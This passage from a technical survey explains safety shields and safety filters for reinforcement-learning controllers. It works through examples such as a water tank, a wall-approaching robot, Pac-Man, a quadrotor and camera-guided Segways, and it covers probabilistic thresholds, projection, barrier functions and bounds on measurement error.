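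A later demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues gave similar results. A simulated drone had to deliver packages while avoiding a second drone, modeled as an opponent that might try to hit it. The shielded drone never collided and learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded drone needed. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after many crashes. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can also slow learning, because a controller may learn something general from the unsafe states the shield keeps it from visiting.

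### The guarantee and its assumptions

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system that starts in the winning region never breaks the rule. This guarantee holds with certainty at every step, with no time limit, during training and afterwards, for any controller. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, meaning that every action it blocks could lead to a violation in some system that fits the model, although perhaps not in the real one. A coarser model fits more systems, so the shield blocks more actions.

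The first assumption is that the model is correct. If a leak in the small tank lets two levels of water escape in one step, closing the valve at level 2 empties the tank. The shield only has to work in systems that match the model, so the game counts anything the model rules out as a win for the controller. Once the shield registers such a change, it allows every action from then on. A real installation therefore needs a separate check that the model still holds. It also needs a fallback for states outside the winning region, for which Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available.

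The valve must also act in time. At level 1 the shield opens it, and the level may rise to 3. If the command to close takes effect one step late, the water reaches 4 or overflows.

The third assumption is that the shield receives the exact state. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a camera classifies an object correctly. The proof that some action is always allowed also applies to true states, so it may not hold when the shield has only an inaccurate reading.

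### A gauge that is off by one level

Suppose the gauge of the small tank can be wrong by one level in either direction. A reading of 2 may then mean that the true level is 1, 2 or 3. The shield can safely allow an action only if it is allowed at all three levels. No action is, because level 1 requires "open", while levels 2 and 3 require "closed".

The designer cannot solve this with a default action. If the valve stays closed, the tank may run dry from level 1, and if it opens, the tank may overflow from level 2 or 3. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that tracks all states consistent with past readings, but in this tank memory only delays the problem. Even if the starting level is known to be 3, two steps with the valve closed can leave it at 1, 2 or 3, and two readings of 2 rule out none of these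 levels.

Another tank has the same valve and levels 0 to 10, with 0 and 10 forbidden. With an exact gauge, opening the valve is safe at level 7 or below, and closing it is safe at level 2 or above. The table shows which actions each tank's shield can allow when the gauge may be off by one level. It excludes forbidden levels from the possible true levels, because the tank can't have reached one if the shield has worked so far.

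| Reading | Tank with levels 0 to 4 | Tank with levels 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | open | open |
| 1 or 2 | nothing | open |
| 3 or 4 | closed | open or closed |
| 5 or 6 | does not occur | open or closed |
| 7 to 10 | does not occur | closed |

In the larger tank, there is at least one allowed action for every reading. Each allowed action is safe at every water level consistent with the reading, so the tank stays in the winning region and the original guarantee holds despite the sensor error.

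The same calculation gives the largest error that a tank can absorb. In a tank with levels 0 to N, opening is safe up to level N − 3 and closing from level 2. If the gauge can be off by e, the shield can allow "open" for readings up to N − 3 − e and "closed" for readings from 2 + e. There is no gap between the two ranges if

2 + e ≤ N − 2 − e, or e ≤ (N − 4) / 2.

With N = 4, the shield cannot handle any sensor error. The smallest tank that can handle an error of one level has N = 6, and with N = 10 the shield can handle an error of up to three levels. The error a shield can handle therefore depends on how much room there is inside the safe set, so a designer who cannot get a more accurate gauge may be able to use a larger tank instead.

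Allowing for larger sensor errors leaves the controller fewer choices. In the larger tank, with an error of one level, the controller can choose between "open" and "closed" at readings 3 to 6. With an error of three levels it never has a choice, because the shield allows only "open" up to a reading of 4 and only "closed" from 5 upwards.

The extra room does not help when the gauge's error exceeds the assumed bound. If the gauge sticks at 5, a shield built for an error of one level keeps allowing both actions, and three openings in a row can raise the true level from 5 to 7, then to 9, and then overflow the tank. A shield built for an error of three levels keeps the valve closed at that reading, so the tank runs dry.

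### When every action carries some risk

The shields described so far block any action that might lead to a violation, however unlikely that violation is. If every action carries some risk, as in the small tank whose valve could add 3, they block every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a model with probabilities and lets the shield permit a limited amount of risk.

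An earlier version of the paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), gives the details. For each action a, a program calculates the risk r(a). This is the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps if the controller takes a now and the safest available actions afterwards. The shield compares it with r*, the risk of the safest action in that state, and allows a if

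δ · r(a) ≤ r*,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 every action does. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows up to twice the lowest risk.

Suppose opening the small tank's valve adds 1 level with probability 60%, 2 with 30% and 3 with 10%, and closing it lowers the tank by 1 level half the time. At level 1, looking one step ahead, opening has a 10% risk of reaching 4 and closing has a 50% risk of reaching 0. With δ = 0.5, the risk limit is 20%, so the shield allows only opening. With δ = 0.2, the limit is 50%, so it allows both.

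An action's risk also depends on the number of steps considered. At level 2, closing the valve has no risk over one step but a 5% risk over two, because half the time the level falls to 1, where even the safest action fails 10% of the time.

A shield with a relative threshold always leaves at least one action available, because the safest action always passes. But it sets no fixed limit on the risk of the actions it allows. If the safest action has a risk of 40%, δ = 0.5 allows an action with a risk of 80%. If one action has no risk, the shield blocks even an action with a risk of one in a million, for any δ above zero. δ is therefore a poor guide to how safe the system will be. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such shields guarantee no limit on the risk accumulated over many steps.

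A fixed ceiling on the risk of each action is easier to interpret, but it can rule out every action. When that happens, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the limit by allowing the action closest to the ceiling and others whose risk is within a set margin of it.

Könighofer and colleagues tested fixed ceilings of 0%, 3% and 5% over 20 steps on a simulated drone in gusty wind. Lower ceilings led to fewer crashes. The drones with ceilings of 3% and 5% learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone, which took a narrow shortcut between buildings, and the drone with a 0% ceiling, which made a long detour.

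Heck and colleagues also prove that probabilistic shields cannot have both of the properties that Alshiekh and colleagues proved for theirs. Suppose a robot is placed in room A or room B with equal probability, each room has a safe door and a fatal one, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal door in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is always fatal. When the robot is in room A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in room B, so it must either block a policy that meets the limit or let through one that does not.

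### Pac-Man and forklifts

Jansen and colleagues tested their relative-threshold shield on Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost counted as a violation. They estimated how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes, and the shield used a ten-step lookahead. The table shows the results over 300 training episodes.

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without shield | With shield | Games won without shield | With shield |
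|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but it fell far short of preventing violations. Even in the smallest maze, a ghost caught the shielded player in 16% of games. Three or four ghosts could surround the player in a manoeuvre that took longer than the ten steps the shield looked ahead, so it detected the danger too late. But looking further ahead lets errors in the estimated behaviour of the ghosts add up, and over an unlimited time the risk is often 100% whatever the player does.

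In a second test, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without hitting other forklifts. Without a shield, it completed 16% of its runs. This rose to 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and to 71% with a shield at the nearest eight. Shielding more crossings made little difference, so a designer can save computation by protecting only the critical places.

Jansen and colleagues also loosened the shield whenever the learner stopped making progress, and tightened it again once progress resumed. This helps the controller finish its task, but it again trades safety for reward, which a separate check is supposed to prevent.

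The largest maze took about six hours of computation, even though the program left out the dots and examined only positions reachable within the next ten steps. These methods go through states and actions one by one, so they do not work directly on continuous actions.

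## A pendulum and a quadrotor: filtering continuous actions

A motor's torque or a rotor's thrust can take infinitely many values, so a safety filter checks only the value the controller proposes rather than listing the allowed ones as a shield does. If the proposed value is unsafe, the filter projects or replaces it. Krasowski and colleagues compared projection, replacement and a form of masking on two simulated control tasks, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each.

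### Two tasks and their safe sets

The pendulum is a 1-metre, 1 kg rod that a motor at the pivot has to hold upright. The state is the angle and the speed of rotation, and the action is the motor's torque. Nothing disturbs the pendulum except gravity.

The quadrotor is a drone that moves only in a vertical plane and must hover at a fixed point. Its six state variables are horizontal position, height, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, and tilt rate. The controller sets the thrust and a tilt command. At every step, a random disturbance, like a light gust, raises or lowers the horizontal and vertical acceleration by up to 0.1 m/s², about 1% of gravity.

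The filter has to allow for every gust within this disturbance bound, however unlikely, so Krasowski and colleagues compute a safe set that does this, called a robust control invariant set. All the filters use the same set, so the comparison is between their ways of handling an unsafe action.

For example, suppose a position must stay between −1 and 1, and each step adds the controller's action and a push of up to 0.1 in either direction. At position 1, the controller has to move back by at least 0.1 in case the next push is outward. If its strongest action is 0.05, steady pushes of 0.1 in one direction will eventually drive the position out of range from any starting point, so no safe set exists.

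### Projection and reachable sets

Projection makes the smallest change to the proposed action a that keeps the next state in the safe set S for every disturbance w in the allowed range W. As an optimisation problem, it reads

minimise ‖ã − a‖² over ã, subject to g(s, ã, w) ∈ S for every w in W,

where s is the present state, ã is the action that the filter carries out, and g gives the next state.

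Suppose the position in the example is 0.7 and the controller proposes an action of 0.5. The next position could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3, so the action is unsafe. The largest safe action is 0.2, which leads to 1.0 at most, so the filter applies 0.2 instead of 0.5. A filter that ignored the push would allow 0.3, and the position could then reach 1.1.

The computer can't test infinitely many disturbances one at a time. It calculates a reachable set, which contains every state that the action could lead to. In the benchmark, the safe set is a region with flat faces, written as Cs ≤ q with one row for each face. The reachable set is a zonotope, a shape that consists of a centre c and a list of directions, the columns of a matrix G, along which the state may differ from c. The action is safe if

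Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q,

where |CG|1 adds up, for each face, how far the shape can extend towards it. For the face "position ≤ 1" and the proposed action of 0.5, the centre is 1.2 and the extension 0.1. The sum is 1.3, so the check fails. With an action of 0.2, the sum is exactly 1.

If the system is linear, the centre moves in proportion to the action and the constraint is linear in ã. The projection is then a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. For a nonlinear system, the calculated shape may be larger than the true reachable set, and the filter then also blocks some safe actions.

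These calculations become slow as the number of state variables grows. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, an alternative, can find the largest safe set even when its shape is irregular, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Krasowski and colleagues put its practical limit at four variables, two fewer than the quadrotor has. Their own check doesn't use this method, but converting the safe set into a list of faces is also too slow for much larger systems.

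### A speed limit near a wall

A control barrier function gives the filter a constraint without a reachable set. It is a function h of the state that measures how much room is left. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −α h,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The room may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what remains, so h can approach zero without falling below it.

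Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and can change its speed instantly. Its distance to the wall, h, shrinks at the robot's speed, v. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes −v ≥ −h, or v ≤ h, with v in metres per second and h in metres. At 2 metres from the wall, the robot may approach at no more than 2 m/s. The filter therefore reduces a controller's request for 3 m/s to 2 m/s and leaves a request for 1.5 m/s unchanged.

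If the controller keeps requesting 3 m/s, the distance falls as 2e⁻ᵗ. The robot is 0.74 metres from the wall after one second and 0.27 metres after two, and it never reaches it. With α = 2, the limit at 2 metres would be 4 m/s, so the filter would leave the first request of 3 m/s unchanged.

If a disturbance may make the robot move up to 0.1 m/s faster than commanded, the limit on its commanded speed at 2 metres falls to 1.9 m/s. The filter also has to run often enough. When it checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot covers at most a tenth of the remaining distance to the wall before the next check. If it checked only once a second, the robot could drive the full 2 metres and touch the wall between checks.

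The hard part is finding h. Distance alone works in the example only because the robot can stop instantly. At 5 metres the rule permits 5 m/s, but a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 6.25 metres to stop from that speed. For such a robot, h has to include the braking distance. Krasowski and colleagues note that h is not easy to find in general, especially when obstacles move. Once the designer has one, the projection is again a quadratic program for any system of the form

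ds/dt = m(s) + b(s)ã,

because the action then enters dh/dt linearly.

### Planning a way out

Before a predictive safety filter accepts an action, it searches several steps ahead for a fallback trajectory, a sequence of later actions that takes the system to a terminal set without breaking a limit. The terminal set is a small safe set for which the designer already has a reliable controller, such as the states in which a vehicle stands still. If the proposed action leaves no such trajectory, the filter looks for the nearest action that leaves one. It applies only the accepted action, then plans again at the next step.

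Suppose a robot drives at whole numbers of metres per second and can slow down by at most 1 m/s every second. It is 7 metres from a wall, and the controller requests 3 m/s. The robot would cover 3 metres in the next second. If it then braked as hard as it could, it would cover another 2 metres and then 1 metre before stopping. The total of 6 metres is less than the distance to the wall, so the filter accepts the request.

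One second later the robot is 4 metres from the wall and the controller requests 3 m/s again. The robot would again need 6 metres, so the filter rejects this speed. At 2 m/s the robot needs only 3 metres, so the filter carries out that action.

Planning further ahead lets the filter allow more actions, but it takes more computation at every step. If the filter could plan only three actions ahead, it would have rejected 3 m/s even at 7 metres, because the robot would still be moving at the end of the plan.

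The optimisation sometimes has no solution. A predictive filter then follows the plan from the previous step until the system reaches the terminal set or the optimisation succeeds again. In the example, the robot would slow down to 1 m/s and then stop. If there are disturbances, the plan has to work for any disturbance within the bound. If the floor is more slippery than the model assumes, the stored plan may also fail. Related methods also allow for measurement error.

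In theory, plain projection always has a solution, because some safe action exists at every state in the safe set. But Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave the solver without a solution. They recommend reusing an earlier solution or switching to a fail-safe controller, which the designer has proved safe. Projection also usually moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe range, which tends to leave few safe actions at the next step, and a few unsafe requests in a row can leave hardly any. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point some way inside the range.

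### What the benchmark found

Replacement needs no optimisation. The substitute is a random safe action in the main comparison and the fail-safe controller's action in a variant.

The benchmark's mask for continuous actions rescales the controller's whole range to fit inside a safe one. If torques run from −10 to 10 and those from −2 to 2 are safe, a request for 5 becomes 1, and requests that were already safe shrink too. The method also needs the safe range to have the same centre as the full range, so if torques from −2 to 8 are safe, it uses only −2 to 2.

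None of the filtered controllers broke a limit during or after training. On the quadrotor, three of the unfiltered controllers still had violation rates of 94% to 96% when Krasowski and colleagues tested them after training. These used the continuous version of proximal policy optimization (PPO) and two other common algorithms for continuous actions, TD3 and SAC. The three controllers' average rewards were between −0.86 and −0.90, where values closer to zero are better.

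The version of PPO that chooses from a finite list of actions did much better without a filter, scoring −0.11 with no violations in 30 test episodes. This result is encouraging, but a controller that commits violations in 10% of episodes would still have a 4% chance of completing 30 without one.

The table shows the quadrotor results for replacement with random safe actions and for projection. Each cell gives the average reward and, in brackets, the share of steps in which the filter changed the action. In the columns marked "with penalty", the learner lost a fixed amount of reward each time the filter intervened, but the rewards shown exclude this penalty. The DQN algorithm learns a value for each action in a finite list.

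| Algorithm | Replacement | Replacement with penalty | Projection | Projection with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) |

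Without a penalty, replacement scored −0.18 on average and intervened in 8% of steps, while projection scored −0.24 and intervened in 37%. The penalty raised the averages to −0.16 and −0.21, though it did not help every algorithm. Some of the differences are small. With continuous PPO, for example, rewards varied by about 0.1 between tests, as much as the gap between the methods. Masking was less consistent, beating both alternatives with TD3 (−0.16) but losing to both with continuous PPO (−0.43).

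Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement did best on average, and they advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive filter. The methods differed less on the pendulum, and masking did well there.

As with the water tank's shield, the results depend on which action the learner records. With discrete PPO and replacement, recording the executed action instead of the proposed one lowered the reward from −0.13 to −0.42, and the filter ended up changing 82% of actions instead of 2%. PPO assumes that its data come from its current policy, which isn't true of randomly chosen replacement actions.

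The two tasks favour filters because the safe set surrounds the point where the controller should hold the system. An action that keeps the drone safe usually also helps it hover, which is one reason most filtered controllers earned much more reward than the unfiltered ones. On a task where the best route passes close to a hazard, a filter can reduce the reward more.

### Several requests, one action

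*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) examines action aliasing, one reason why projection can hinder learning. Action aliasing occurs when the filter maps several unsafe actions to the same safe one. At 2 metres from the wall, requests for 3, 5 and 50 m/s all become 2 m/s, so they lead to the same next state and reward.

Suppose the best speed at that point is 1 m/s, but the policy currently requests 3 m/s. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the total reward to expect after each action, and adjust the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. Above 2 m/s the estimate should be flat, because every request there results in 2 m/s. Training therefore doesn't lower the request, and the robot keeps driving at 2 m/s. When an action has several components, the estimate is flat only in the direction that points straight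 out of the safe range, so the policy can still improve along the edge.

The effect depends on whether training treats the filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. If the filter is part of the environment, the learner receives only its requests and their results, and the critic has to learn the filter's effect from them. If the filter is the last layer of the policy, the program calculates the derivative of the executed action with respect to the request. The executed action is the same for all requests between 3 and 3.1 m/s, so the derivative and the resulting update are both zero.

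Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both designs, but learning can differ. When the filter is in the environment, an inaccurate critic can help because it rounds off the corner at 2 m/s and may leave some slope beyond it. In the other design, the zero derivative remains.

They tested both designs on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task with obstacles, and a building's energy system. With TD3, several runs failed to converge when the filter was part of the policy, which hurt the results on every task except the pendulum. They did not see this problem when the filter was part of the environment. A2C, which draws its actions at random and has a critic that scores only states, makes identical updates in both designs.

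A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction,

w‖a − ã‖²,

where w is a weight that the designer chooses. A request for 3 m/s at the wall then costs w and a request for 5 m/s costs 9w, so the learner has a reason to ask for less. The fixed penalty in the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues creates a step at the edge of the safe range, but all requests beyond it cost the same, so a perfectly accurate critic would still be flat there. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often did better than fixed ones or none.

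The filter stops every unsafe action whatever the weight w is, so this penalty, unlike those in the strategy game, does not have to keep the system safe. A badly chosen w affects only how well the controller does its task, but with the filter in the environment, a large weight made some pendulum controllers much worse. With A2C, the penalty clearly helped on the pendulum and quadrotor but slightly reduced the reward in the navigation task, where the shortest safe route runs close to the obstacles.

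When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty cannot remove the zero derivative. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second critic to predict future corrections from the original request. They also test a simpler term that penalises only the current correction. Both improved TD3 on all four tasks, and on each task the better of the two did at least as well as the penalised version with the filter in the environment. But putting the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

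### What a filter costs in reward

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that, under certain conditions, a hard filter does not lower the reward a controller can eventually reach, contrary to what researchers often assume. They compare the filtered controller with the best policy that never breaks the limit, so a policy that takes a shortcut through a forbidden area may still earn more.

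The result requires that:

- the filter uses the largest possible safe set, passes every action that is certain to keep the system inside it, and turns every other action into one that does;
- every training run starts in that set;
- the system, the reward and the filter do not change over time, and the reward has an upper and a lower limit;
- the learning algorithm converges on ordinary problems of this type, and the filter does not upset the conditions it needs, such as enough exploration;
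- the same filter stays on after training.

The proof compares two ways of choosing the best action. With V as the value of the next state s′ and φ(s, a) as the action that the filter carries out, it shows that

max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE V(s′) ] = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γE V(s′) ].

The left side maximizes over every action the learner could request, with the filter applied, while the right side maximizes over safe actions only. The filter always outputs a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged, so both sides cover the same set of executed actions and the two maximums are equal. Applying this argument at every step shows that the best total reward is also the same.

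Action aliasing is consistent with the theorem. Many policies can be optimal, because requests for 3 m/s and 50 m/s earn the same reward at the wall, and an algorithm that is guaranteed to converge will find one of them. Training with large neural networks usually lacks that guarantee, and it can get stuck on the flat part of the critic long before it reaches the best reward.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. The barrier filter in the wall example does not meet it, because a robot that can stop instantly could safely drive at 3 m/s until just before the wall. With the filter, the robot takes 1.4 seconds to go from 2 metres to half a metre from the wall, compared with 0.5 seconds at 3 m/s. If the reward depends on speed, the filter lowers the best achievable reward, and training cannot recover the difference. Filters that overestimate the reachable set or assume too large a disturbance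 have the same effect. If the disturbances are unbounded, the safe set that the theorem assumes may not exist.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a two-wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting walls or pillars. In another, it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing a wall. Exact methods cannot handle the 40 or more quantities the robot observes, so the researchers trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe each state is.

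One filter relied directly on the network's estimate and switched to the fallback when it was too low. Because the network makes errors, some violations still occurred, though fewer than without a filter. Oh and colleagues chose this filter's threshold by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest reward and fewest violations, which makes the filter look somewhat better than it is.

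The other filter worked like a predictive safety filter. It simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepted the action only if the robot slowed almost to a stop without an accident. This filter had no violations in either task over five random seeds. Its final reward matched unfiltered SAC's in the goal task and was clearly higher in the circle task, where unfiltered robots kept running into the wall as they tried to go faster.

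The count of zero covers only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps in simulation without a filter. The robot was also simulated, so the experiment does not show how the filter would perform if its predictions were wrong.

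## A camera-guided robot: barrier conditions with a bounded measurement error

The filters in the previous section use the exact state from a simulator. A robot that finds its position with a camera has only an estimate, and a barrier condition that holds at the estimated position may not hold at the true one.

In the wall example, the filter allowed a speed of at most h metres per second at a distance of h metres. Suppose the camera overstates the distance by 0.5 metres. At a measured 2 metres, the filter allows 2 m/s, although the true distance is 1.5 metres and the limit should be 1.5 m/s. The robot slows down as the measured distance shrinks, but it hits the wall at 0.5 m/s because the camera still shows 0.5 metres there.

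If the designer knows that the camera is never off by more than 0.5 metres, the filter can subtract that bound from the reading. The speed limit at a measured 2 metres then falls from 2 to 1.5 m/s, and the robot no longer reaches the wall. It stops half a metre short if the camera is accurate, and a full metre short if the camera understates the distance by 0.5 metres.

Now suppose the camera overestimates the distance to the wall by 0.8 metres. At a measured 2 metres, the robot is really 1.2 metres away, and the filter still allows 1.5 m/s. The filter lets the robot approach a measured distance of 0.5 metres, which is really 0.3 metres past the wall. The robot hits the wall after about 1.6 seconds, at 0.3 m/s. The filter reports no problem, because the measured distance satisfies its condition all the way to the wall.

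### Deriving the stricter condition

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend this subtraction to any system of the form used in the previous section, in which the action enters linearly. In such a system the remaining room h changes at the rate

dh/dt = p(s) + q(s)·ã,

where p is the rate with no action and q is the effect of each unit of action. The ordinary barrier condition then becomes

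p(s) + q(s)·ã + αh(s) ≥ 0.

The filter has only the measured state ŝ, which differs from the true state s by at most ε. Dean and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to bound how much the left side can differ between the two states. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its value can change per unit of change in the state. For example, if p has a constant of 3 per metre, a position error of 0.5 metres changes p by at most 1.5.

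With Lp, Lq and Lh as the constants of the three functions, the left side can change by at most ε(Lp + αLh + Lq‖ã‖). Subtracting this from its value at the measured state gives the measurement-robust condition:

p(ŝ) + q(ŝ)·ã + αh(ŝ) − ε(Lp + αLh + Lq‖ã‖) ≥ 0.

Any action that passes this test also satisfies the ordinary condition at the true state, as long as the measurement error is within the bound. In the wall example, p is 0, q is −1 everywhere, and h changes by 1 metre for each metre the robot moves, so Lp and Lq are 0 and Lh is 1. With α = 1, the condition reduces to v ≤ ĥ − ε, which is the rule above.

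The term with ‖ã‖ increases the required safety margin for larger actions. When the effect of an action depends on the state, an error in the measured state causes an error in the predicted effect that grows with the size of the action. This term also turns the filter's quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which a computer can still solve quickly.

Dean and colleagues assume that each reading corresponds to exactly one state. A camera in a corridor with identical doors breaks this assumption, because the same image fits several positions and the estimated position could be wrong by many metres.

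### When no action passes

Each extra unit of action, in the best direction, adds |q(ŝ)| to the left side of the condition and takes away εLq. If the gain is larger than the loss, a strong enough action always passes. Otherwise the best the filter can do is nothing, and the condition has a solution only if the system is safe enough without any action. Dean and colleagues combine the two cases into a limit on the error:

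ε < max( |q(ŝ)| / Lq , (p(ŝ) + αh(ŝ)) / (Lp + αLh) ).

For instance, suppose a robot drives towards a pillar at a fixed speed and can only steer. It should steer left if it is left of the pillar's centre line, and right if it is on the other side. The camera measures it as 0.3 metres to the left, with an error bound of 0.5 metres, so it may be as far as 0.2 metres to the right. Steering left could therefore bring it closer to the pillar, and steering harder would make that worse. The condition has a solution only while the pillar is far enough away for the robot to continue without steering.

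The limit on ε depends on the measured state, which a designer doesn't know in advance. Dean and colleagues halve both terms and evaluate them at the true state to guarantee a solution for every estimate that state could produce. A barrier function that works with exact readings may fail this test, and the designer then needs a better sensor or a different h.

The formula also assumes that the action can be as large as necessary. At a measured 0.3 metres from the wall, with an error bound of 0.5 metres, the robot must back away at 0.2 m/s or more. If it has no reverse gear, it is in a stuck state, even if the camera is accurate and the robot could safely stay where it is.

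Dean and colleagues mention a common workaround, a slack variable δ that lets the action violate the condition by δ, with a large penalty in the optimisation. The filter then always returns an action, but the limit is no longer a hard constraint whenever δ is above zero. If δ stays small, the violation stays limited, which may be tolerable for a robot with some spare room.

### The Segway experiments

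Dean and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. Its tilt and tilt rate had to stay in a range around the balance point. In the first test, they subtracted a constant 0.2 (presumably radians, or about 11 degrees) from the measured tilt. The Segway left the safe range with the ordinary filter but stayed within it with the robust filter, whose error bound was also set to 0.2.

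In the second test, a program estimated position and tilt from the images of a fixed virtual camera. It was trained on 800 images labelled with readings that contained random noise. The ordinary filter failed again, in a run where the estimation error peaked at 0.183. The robust filter kept the Segway safe in a run where the error peaked at 0.201. That is slightly above the bound of 0.2 assumed in the proof, so safety in that run depended partly on slack elsewhere in the calculation.

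In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a real Segway with a stereo camera. The Segway had to stay within 2 metres of its starting point along a line, while its controller was set to drive it forward at 1 m/s.

Distance to the line is not a valid h for this vehicle, because a Segway has to lean back to brake, and its wheels must first roll forward to make it lean back. The filter therefore used simulation, as a predictive filter does. At each step, it simulated one second of a backup controller that brings the vehicle upright, and checked that the simulated path led safely into a small backup set. The filter ran on the vehicle's own computer and applied the robust condition to points along this path 250 times a second.

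Cosner and colleagues set the error bound at 0.4 metres by comparing the camera's position estimates with those from a motion-capture system, which they treated as the true positions. They assumed no error in the speed, tilt and tilt rate, because the wheel encoders and inertial sensor that measure them are much more accurate than the camera.

| Test | Position error | Ordinary filter | Robust filter |
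|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | constant 0.4 m | crosses the line after 3 s | stays behind it |
| Real Segway | camera, assumed at most 0.4 m | crosses the line after 6.7 s | stays behind it |

When the real vehicle used the ordinary filter, its estimated position never crossed the line, so a log of the estimates would have shown a safe run.

This is good evidence that the correction works on hardware, but it comes from one manoeuvre in one direction. Both papers applied the filter to a conventional controller, and the only learned component was the image program in the simulation. The guarantee, like a shield's, covers any controller, but neither experiment tests the filter with reinforcement learning.

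### Where the bound comes from

Tests can't establish the largest possible error, which the proof needs, because a later run may exceed the largest error seen so far. If the error stays within 0.4 metres in 20 independent runs, the true share of runs that exceed 0.4 metres could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The test runs also have to resemble later use. The Segway's camera system estimates position by adding up small movements, so its error can grow with the distance travelled, and a bound from short trials may fail on a long drive.

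For learned image programs, Dean and colleagues propose a bound that depends on the training data near each state:

error ≤ Lγ + σ / √n,

where n is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the state, σ reflects the noise in their labels, and L describes how quickly images and states change together. Suppose L = 1, γ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. With 25 examples nearby the bound is 0.2, and with 100 it is 0.15. It never falls below 0.1 unless γ shrinks, which leaves fewer examples within reach.

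With this and the limit on ε, the designer can work out how many images to collect in each part of the safe set. More are needed where the robust condition is hardest to satisfy. Machine learning usually minimises the average error, which can be small even if the program fails badly in a few rarely photographed positions. The formula relies on a result that holds with high probability at one fixed reading, and Dean and colleagues acknowledge that extending it to a whole region is not trivial.

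The Lipschitz constants are a second source of doubt because, in both Segway papers, some were estimated by sampling states and taking the steepest slope at or between the samples. That slope is usually below the true maximum, so the margin may be too small even if the error bound is right.

### Estimates that combine readings over time

Most robots estimate their state from a series of readings. An estimator such as a Kalman filter predicts the next state from a model, then corrects the prediction with each new reading. The estimator's error changes over time, and the safety filter's actions affect future estimates.

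The proof by Cosner and colleagues assumes that some action always satisfies the robust condition, and the hardware experiment left that question open. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) proves that such an action exists, even with limited motors. Its filter also simulates a backup controller, but it surrounds the simulated path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path. The whole tube must stay in the safe region and end in a small backup set. If the starting estimate passes this test, the backup controller can keep the real system safe from then on, using only actions the motors can deliver.

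The tube widens as the simulation runs further ahead. The general formula multiplies the present error by e^(Lτ), where τ is the time ahead and L combines the system's Lipschitz constants with the largest action. With an error of 0.1 metres and L = 1 per second, the tube's radius is 0.27 metres after one second and 0.74 metres after two. Van Wijk and colleagues warn that this general bound can be too wide to be practical.

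Their result also requires that:

- the sensor noise never exceeds a known limit;
- the estimator has a known error bound at all times;
- the model of the system is exact, with no outside disturbance;
- the backup controller holds the system in the backup set despite the estimation error there.

The last condition is easier to meet if the backup set lies where the sensor works well. For a camera, van Wijk and colleagues suggest a place with many visual features. They tested the method only in numerical simulations, including one of a rotating spacecraft.

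*Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) relaxes a different requirement, the bound on estimation error. It estimates the quantities in the barrier condition directly, and its proof needs only a one-sided bound on their error. In the wall example, an error that makes the wall look closer can't cause a crash, so the filter needs a bound only on how much the camera overstates the distance. The simulations in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) deliberately introduce error in the harmful direction by placing the estimate deeper in the safe set than the true state, and an ordinary barrier filter running on that estimate then breaks the limit.

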